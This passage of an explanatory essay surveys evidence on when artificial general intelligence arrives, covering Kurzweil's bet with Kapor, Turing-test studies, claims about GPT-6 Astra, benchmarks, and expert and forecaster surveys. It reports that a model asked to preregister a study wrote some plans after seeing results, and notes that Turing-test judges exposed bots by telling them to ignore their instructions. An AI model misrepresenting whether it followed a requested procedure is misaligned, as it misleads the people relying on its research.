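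The newer criterion is harder to meet, because an ordinary person can pass a Turing test without being able to design a bridge or diagnose a rare disease. It is also harder to check, because Kurzweil has not said which fields count, who the most skilled people are or who will decide. He plans to publish a book in 2029 with a title that translates as "AGI Is Here!" His record of grading his own predictions is a good reason for someone else to judge whether the criterion has been met.

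### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

An outside judge already exists for Kurzweil's original criterion, the Turing test. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

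Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience. Much of what they know about having a body, feeling emotions and living among others is tacit, so they never write it down. A computer that learned from books would lack this knowledge, and a clever judge could expose the gap by asking about being human. Kurzweil was relying on scientists to reverse engineer the brain in time.

Turing left many details of his test open, including how long it should last. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets them out for the bet:

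1. A committee of three chooses three human judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people who represent them, sit on the committee and choose its third member.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each. That makes eight hours for each judge and 24 in all.
3. Each judge then decides whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
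4. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

The computer must meet both conditions. Suppose the judges rank it 3, 2 and 4, for a median of 3, while the foils have medians of 4, 2 and 1. The computer beats two of the foils, so it passes the ranking test. If lenient judges called all four candidates human but each ranked the computer least human, it would meet the condition on verdicts but fail the ranking test. The ranking therefore keeps Kapor from losing merely because judges are reluctant to call anyone a machine.

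The judges and foils may not use machine intelligence to enhance their own. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify whether the computer has to pass every one. Kurzweil or a member of the committee can call a session before 2029 if they raise the money for it. If the foundation finds these early sessions too burdensome, it doesn't have to hold more than two. The final session is due in 2029.

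Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win his bet. In October 2025, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 85 per cent for Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The forecast applies only to the bet's particular rules, and a win for Kurzweil would not show that AI had matched the best people in every field.

### Why a five-minute pass doesn't settle it

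In 2014 the organisers of a contest claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a transcript of his own conversation with it and did not claim the money from his bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

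*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) makes the strongest claim so far. The study used 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each questioner exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The table shows how often questioners picked the AI as the person across 1,023 games.

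| AI system | Share of games in which questioners took it for the person |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

A score of 50 per cent means that questioners couldn't tell the difference. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, scored much higher when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The researchers had chosen this character after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. A team that entered a computer for Kapor's bet could prepare it in the same way, so this choice doesn't make the result unfair.

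This test was harder than one Jones and Bergen ran earlier because each questioner talked to both a person and a machine and could compare them directly. In the earlier test, each questioner talked to only one or the other, and GPT-4 passed as human 54 per cent of the time. In other three-party tests, questioners had identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

The experiment also weakens Kapor's argument. Questions about human experiences, which he expected to expose the machine, were among the least effective that people tried. People have evidently written enough about their bodies, feelings and daily lives for a language model to talk about them convincingly for five minutes.

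But these judges were easy to fool. In almost a quarter of games, questioners decided that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows a short list of rules, was the human and the real person was not. Most questioners made small talk. The most accurate were those who said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions, and a judge who had prepared for the bet would know such methods.

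The time limit matters even more. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would have about 230 messages, enough for a judge to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game or look for contradictions in its life story. If each of the three judges in the bet had the same 73 per cent chance of being wrong after the longer interview, GPT-4.5 would fool at least two of them about 82 per cent of the time. It would still have to pass the ranking test. So the result leaves Kurzweil well placed to win, but nobody can tell from five-minute conversations how a model would do after two hours with a determined judge.

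### Predictions within a lifetime

Some critics explain Kurzweil's dates by his age. Kevin Kelly, a writer who had debated the singularity with Kurzweil, popularised the claim that people tend to predict that great breakthroughs will come just in time for them to benefit. He named it the Maes-Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had collected predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates clustered around the year each forecaster would turn seventy.

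Kurzweil's 2029 date fits the claim rather well. He was 57 in 2005, when an average American man of that age could expect to live until about 2028. His 2045 date, when he would be 97, fits only if one also accepts his forecast that medicine will abolish death from old age, which would put almost any date within his lifetime.

One man's dates can't establish a general tendency, however. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, comparing each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the claim were true, many of the dates should have fallen shortly before the forecaster's expected death, but they found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasts did put AI between 15 and 25 years away. A prediction at that distance can attract attention without soon embarrassing the forecaster, whatever his age.

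Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, reported that an error in the same paper affected its comparison of experts with non-experts. The paper tested the lifetime claim in a separate analysis. In any case, a forecaster who badly wants to live until 2045 may still have calculated the date correctly, so the calculation has to be checked whatever the motive.

### From gadgets to the singularity

Even if everyone accepted a good score for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, it would be weaker evidence about 2045 than it seems, because many of the predictions depended on the same trend. If computer chips become small and cheap, people will carry computers, replace disks with electronic memory, read books on screens and translate speech with their phones. A forecaster who gets fifty such predictions right may have made only one important correct forecast.

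The predictions also differ in difficulty. Armstrong's volunteers gave their best score for 2019 to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second-best score went to a more impressive forecast, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. A hit rate counts both equally. It also has no obvious standard of comparison, because nobody asked a group of engineers in 1999 to make equally specific predictions about the same subjects.

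Some of Kurzweil's predictions came true for reasons outside his theory. He predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019 but at least briefly true in many places in 2020, when a pandemic closed schools and offices. The change depended on technology that already existed, which counts partly in his favour. But people had been able to meet online for years and had mostly preferred not to, which suggests that forecasts should not rely on what machines can do to predict how people will use them.

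Kurzweil's record is more useful for judging his 2029 forecast than his 2045 one. The 2029 forecast is mostly about software, where he seems to have done best, and the Kapor bet is a fair test of at least its original version. The 2045 forecast also depends on the tiny robots that are meant to merge people with machines, and winning the bet would not speed their development. The robots require advances in hardware and medicine, where his predictions have most often been too early. In 2002 he expected billions of them in people's brains by 2029, and he now expects them in the 2030s.

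## What tests of current AI systems show about generality

If Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang are right, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 came true about three years early. Brockman, OpenAI's president, introduced the company's GPT-6 Astra model to reporters on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that began it. Three days later Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

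Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" with no single threshold, as The Hornet's *Special Edition* notes, and left readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI's launch posts listed test scores but did not use the term AGI, according to The Next Web (2026). Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and his post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra. Nvidia profits when people believe such claims, which doesn't make Huang wrong but is a good reason to look for other evidence.

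Huang had already declared AGI once that year, as Kahn (2026) reported in March in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* That time he did have a criterion, which R&D World describes as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. The criterion is too hard as a measure of ordinary ability, because hardly anyone could create a billion-dollar app. It is also too narrow, because a program that could only write apps might meet it with some luck.

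### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests for general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. The society, which represents AGI researchers, started from the position that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

Most of the evidence about Astra comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. These are some of the scores that OpenAI reported:

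| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---:|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many academic fields | 57.2% |
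| AutomationBench | Carry out a workflow of many steps | 41.4% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because some of the tests are much harder than others. Almost nobody could solve a Tier 4 problem, whereas a trained clerk could probably complete many of the workflows. If so, Astra is further ahead of people in mathematics, and further behind them in clerical work, than it appears from the table.

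However, Astra is better at clerical work than OpenAI's previous model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra took 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while the previous model took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 per cent.

For two of the older tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only earlier GPT models. That is reasonable for the Turing test, since a newer model can probably hold a conversation at least as well. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something its designers can't account for. The problem is that engineers can rarely explain in detail how a large neural network produced any particular output, so almost anything it writes might pass.

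The society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Several tests on the society's list are hard to run on a language model. Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree as a person would. That could take three or four years, and AI companies now replace their leading models within months.

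OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company's own test of such work, GDPval, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no GDPval score for Astra in the launch announcement or the accompanying safety document. A high score would have been closer to the charter's definition than a mathematics score, but it would not have proved much, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs held over months.

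The society also had to decide which system it was judging. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe moving fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra wrote the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check. The society argued that abilities spread across several AI systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. Otherwise, a company could claim AGI by adding up the best results of a dozen specialized systems.

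### Ten tasks and a bet

The hardest item on the society's list comes from a bet. In late 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and odds of 10 to 1. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks, which come from Marcus's earlier essays, include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

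Some of the tasks are far harder. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Three of the ten require work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize. The pass mark strengthens the objection because it is above seven, so Brundage can't win unless an AI does at least one of those three. Most people, including most Pulitzer winners, would fail such a test.

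Marcus's view of Astra changed within days. He wrote that as far as he knew no AI had yet done any of the tasks, as quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. By 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the task about translating proofs, and its results on unfamiliar games resemble the one about video games. Marcus has a stake in the bet, so his count can't replace a ruling by independent judges, but even doubling it would leave Astra well short of eight.

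### Learning unfamiliar games

Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The test consists of small turn-based games that the player has never seen and that come with no instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to explore, learn how the game behaves from the effects of its own moves, decide what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

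The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as whether it finishes. For comparison, the non-profit that runs the test had about 500 members of the public play the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out anyone who gave up. A program that got through a level only by trying thousands of moves would score badly against it.

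When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.37 per cent, and a revised version of the launch paper in April raised the best score to 0.50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning it does before acting:

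| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, so the fairest comparison is within a row. At the low setting, Astra's score rose from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent when it kept its reasoning. The model was the same in both columns, so under the Standard harness it mostly lacked a good way to remember what it had already worked out. Oddly, Astra's Standard score was higher with no extra reasoning than with a little.

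Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers discount Astra's higher score, 99.9 per cent, because rival developers can't use the same adapter. That is a good objection to using the score to rank Astra against other models, but a weaker one to the claim that Astra can learn these games, since people don't have to write down everything they want to remember between moves either. ARC Prize publishes both scores, but believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

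With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize was surprised, because it had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra also made up a compact notation for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver that it extended to handle combat and then patrols.

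Astra was less cost-efficient. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, $18,817 would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than one for each game in the test. The cost of AI may fall quickly, but it matters if AGI is defined by what it can do for an employer.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a machine that can't learn a game people can learn is not AGI, but success at every game in the set shows only that this particular gap has closed. ARC Prize warned at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning for Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. By contrast, a manager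 who takes over a failing shop faces customers who change their minds, suppliers who may be lying and no agreed definition of success.

A related weakness of any published set of tasks is that developers can prepare for the kind of task it contains. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* therefore proposes letting a judge design any experience for the AI, without revealing it in advance. This would be a better test of generality, but different judges would set different tasks, making it harder to compare models or repeat a result.

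### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures how well models handle longer tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. Task length refers to human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon might do the work in ten minutes.

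The curve can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). That is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon if k is 1, and a sixteenth if k is 0.5.

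METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A programmer who can check the result in a minute may be happy with a model that succeeds half the time. A hospital processing drug orders would need a success rate far above 80 per cent, and the horizon would then be even shorter.

These two figures also show that a task's difficulty for the model depends on more than its length. If the model failed only through slips that were equally likely in every minute of work, a 50 per cent chance of success at 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80 per cent chance at about 93 minutes. The actual figure was 27 minutes, so the model failed at more of the short tasks than such slips would explain, yet it still completed many long ones. People would rank the tasks by difficulty in quite a different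 order from the one the model's results suggest.

METR's 50 per cent horizons have grown quickly:

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

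The first four figures come from a table METR published in January 2026 with a new set of tasks, which raised the value for Opus 4.5 above the original estimate. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. This makes little difference to the trend, because the horizon grew more than 200-fold in three years.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails, and few of METR's tasks are long enough that the newest models fail them. "At least 16 hours" could therefore mean 20 hours or 100. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to find skilled people and time them for days or weeks on each one. METR also tested Mythos Preview about six months before OpenAI released Astra, so the last usable figure is little help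 in judging what Brockman and Huang said.

The tasks are also narrower than the phrase "time horizon" suggests. They come from fields where AI is strong and a program can often check the answer. A 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean a model can run a two-day negotiation or look after a school class.

### Uneven ability

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried to find out how far this strength extends beyond software. In November 2026, he described his early trials of Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people face to face, and most complete jobs. He judged Fable to be "almost" AGI, or what he calls jagged AGI, because it still fell well behind people at parts of many tasks.

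In one successful trial, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable worked out how to set the lights and read the knob by reading the code of the apps that controlled the keyboard. It wrote six playable games, all on the first attempt.

Mollick then told Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming local water and park projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of his business students. But he stopped before Fable could run the business, partly because he feared it would charge customers for a poor product. The trial therefore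 tested only planning, which is easier to do from a desk than running a business.

The weaknesses were mostly in judgement. Mollick asked for an enjoyable website about a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable first produced an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests, then a childish game that involved ringing bells. It could fix each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

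A research project had similar faults. Fable found that company registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same percentage when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But he had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly registering its methods before seeing the results. Fable kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything.

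These trials are informal evidence. One enthusiastic user chose the tasks and judged the results, no human expert attempted the same tasks for comparison, and nobody had fully checked the research. The trials are useful mainly because they show what benchmarks tend to miss. A benchmark supplies the goal and the scoring rule, whereas Mollick's requests left Fable to decide what a good result looks like and when to stop.

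More controlled results also show uneven ability. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage. ARC Prize's comparison of harnesses is better evidence about current systems because it changed only the harness and kept the model and the games the same.

### Whether AGI is already here

The case that AGI has already arrived rests mainly on the breadth of what models can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities. A model has to pick up some physics or law to predict the next word in a physics lecture or a court judgment. In people, language is a separate faculty, so someone who loses speech through brain damage may still play chess. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such division, so users can ask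 them for almost anything.

The writer Robin Sloan also concludes that AGI is here, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Sloan contrasts language models, which turned out to have many purposes, with earlier landmark systems that each had one, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Forrester accepts that AGI is here too, but rates it as barely competent and accuses critics of moving the threshold towards superintelligence. It cites Marcus, who helped to write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published and then answered Huang with his ten tasks. The charge is partly unfair, because the ten tasks come from a bet that is older than that definition, and Marcus did not invent them to exclude Astra.

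Critics reply that a system can attempt almost anything and still lack something essential. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra could test this by giving it and a class of children the same tasks. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is a high standard for human-level AI, because most adults couldn't do Goertzel's work.

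Physical skill is the most obvious gap. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to joke, fight, grease a car, read Shakespeare and engage in office politics. Language models can read Shakespeare and tell a joke, but they would need a capable robot to grease a car or have a fight. This gap counts against AGI if the term means automating most of the economy's work, which includes jobs such as car repair, but not if it means intelligence alone, since a paralysed person is no less intelligent for being unable to grease a car.

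Continual learning is a more serious gap for office work. A new employee who makes a mistake in March will usually avoid it in June. Astra's success with the Provider Adapter shows that a model can build on what it discovered within one game, but not that it can do the same over months of changing work. Notes and saved histories may be enough for this. However, Mollick had to correct Fable's taste several times within a single project, which suggests that written records don't easily replace experience of what a particular person wants.

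Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney goes further and argues that the public evidence can't establish AGI, because nobody has a stable enough definition to judge it by. Her criticism applies to Brockman and Huang, who gave no definition in September. It applies less to definitions that come with a criterion, but it is hard to find any definition under which AGI arrived in September 2026. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most valuable work, and Astra's scores of 59.3 per cent on office tasks and 41.4 per cent on workflows are poor evidence that it does. If AGI only requires breadth, as Agüera y Arcas believes, it arrived several years before Astra.

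## What surveys and forecasters say about the date

Brockman and Huang think AGI is already here, while AI researchers in the largest surveys have put human-level AI in the 2040s or later. Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI is improving, but a large part comes from how the questions are worded.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces such surveys back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London. Most of them thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. Those fifty years ended in 2022, so they were right by any definition that requires machines to do most human work.

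### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys since 2016. Its main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents estimate when HLMI will become feasible, even if employers adopt it later.

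*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey the 50 per cent date had been 2060, and it had moved by only one year since 2016. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

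AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but did not publish the answers until September 2026. The 50 per cent date was now 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents, and about 10 per cent of those contacted replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in the venues that supplied the sample. The answers are also nearly two years old, so no respondent had seen Astra.

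Not every survey shows the date getting closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which machine-learning researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2060. Among a small group who had also answered an earlier survey, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could easily be chance in so few people.

The answer depends heavily on how AI Impacts asks for a date. It asks half the respondents in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the 50 per cent date was 17 years away for the first half and 34 years away for the second, or 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight, so it is partly a product of that mixture, and Grace and colleagues don't know which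 version is more accurate. But the surveys used the same two versions each year, so the shift from 2060 to 2047 probably reflects a real change of opinion.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks when labour will be fully automated, which it defines as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the 50 per cent date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

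The gap appears in all four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, put full automation 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The blogger thezvi asks in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents really expect machines to do everything better than people and then sit unused for generations. Different random groups answered the two questions, so individual respondents were not contradicting themselves. But random groups of this size should give similar dates if they take the questions to mean the same thing.

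Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations:

- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may become more cautious about "every occupation" than someone asked only about "every task".
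- Respondents may think of an occupation as including physical work, and of a task as something done at a desk.
- They may have dated the adoption of machines, despite the instruction to date feasibility.
- Only the question about tasks told them to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

Disruption is the least convincing explanation, because it could add 69 years only if it were very likely. The other three seem plausible, and together they suggest that people find "every task" easier to imagine because it is more abstract.

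The statistical method then magnifies the difference. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves and reads off the year when the average reaches 50 per cent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI rose from 10 per cent by 2027 to 50 per cent by 2047, or two percentage points a year. For occupations it rose from 10 per cent by 2037 to 50 per cent by 2116, only half a point a year. If everyone became ten points less confident, the date for HLMI would be about five years later and the date for occupations about twenty years later.

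This explains only part of the gap. If the forecast for occupations follows a straight line between its two points, the chance of automating every occupation is only 15 per cent in 2047, when the chance for every task is 50 per cent, so the respondents did judge the two descriptions differently. A newspaper could therefore use the same survey to report that researchers expect machines to overtake people in about twenty years or in about ninety.

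### A panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). FRI asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The FRI defines AGI as a system on general sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is judged against how well people performed in 2025, and it may cost at most five times as much as human labour. Because the standard is fixed at 2025, it doesn't move over time as the threshold in OpenAI's charter does. The event being forecast is that more than half of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists.

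The median expert gave this event an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it happens before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read these answers as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but that ignores the other 20 per cent. If the medians are treated as one person's view, the calculation is:

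1. The chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 per cent.
2. The chance by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent, and by 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent.
3. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057.

The two medians may come from different people, so the result is only approximate. Suppose one panellist answers 50 per cent and 2040, another 80 per cent and 2060, and a third 90 per cent and 2050. The medians are 80 per cent and 2050, a pair none of them gave.

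The panel's earlier questions show another effect of wording. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. On average, experts predicted that 23 per cent would choose the rapid one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the survey had a major flaw because even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Respondents who expected much less had no suitable option, and some may have taken the slow scenario as a sign of what experts consider normal.

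### Two questions on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast at any time. The site has two questions about AGI, and the predicted dates are about four years apart.

The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, asks for a "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game quickly. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly state that it could meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

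The harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It includes a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, in which people can also send images and audio files, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, write working programs and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The robot task requires more than intelligence, while the FRI's definition leaves out physical work.

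In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The FRI panel's date and these forecasters' date differ by almost two decades, but both could be right, because a system could pass the four Metaculus tests and still be a poor lawyer, accountant or manager.

The two questions are more precise than most definitions of AGI, but either may stay open for some time after a system could meet its criteria, because a company with a powerful new model has little reason to test it on an Atari game or a model car. Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" doesn't resolve the easier question, because he didn't claim that Astra met that question's criteria.

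The median date for the harder question moved later during 2025, while the dates in the AI Impacts surveys had been moving earlier. On Metaculus, the median was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 in August and June 2033 in October, when the Metaculus forecast gave a 75 per cent chance by June 2045. In March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. New forecasters joined throughout 2025, so the movement may partly reflect who was forecasting.

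### The AI Futures Project

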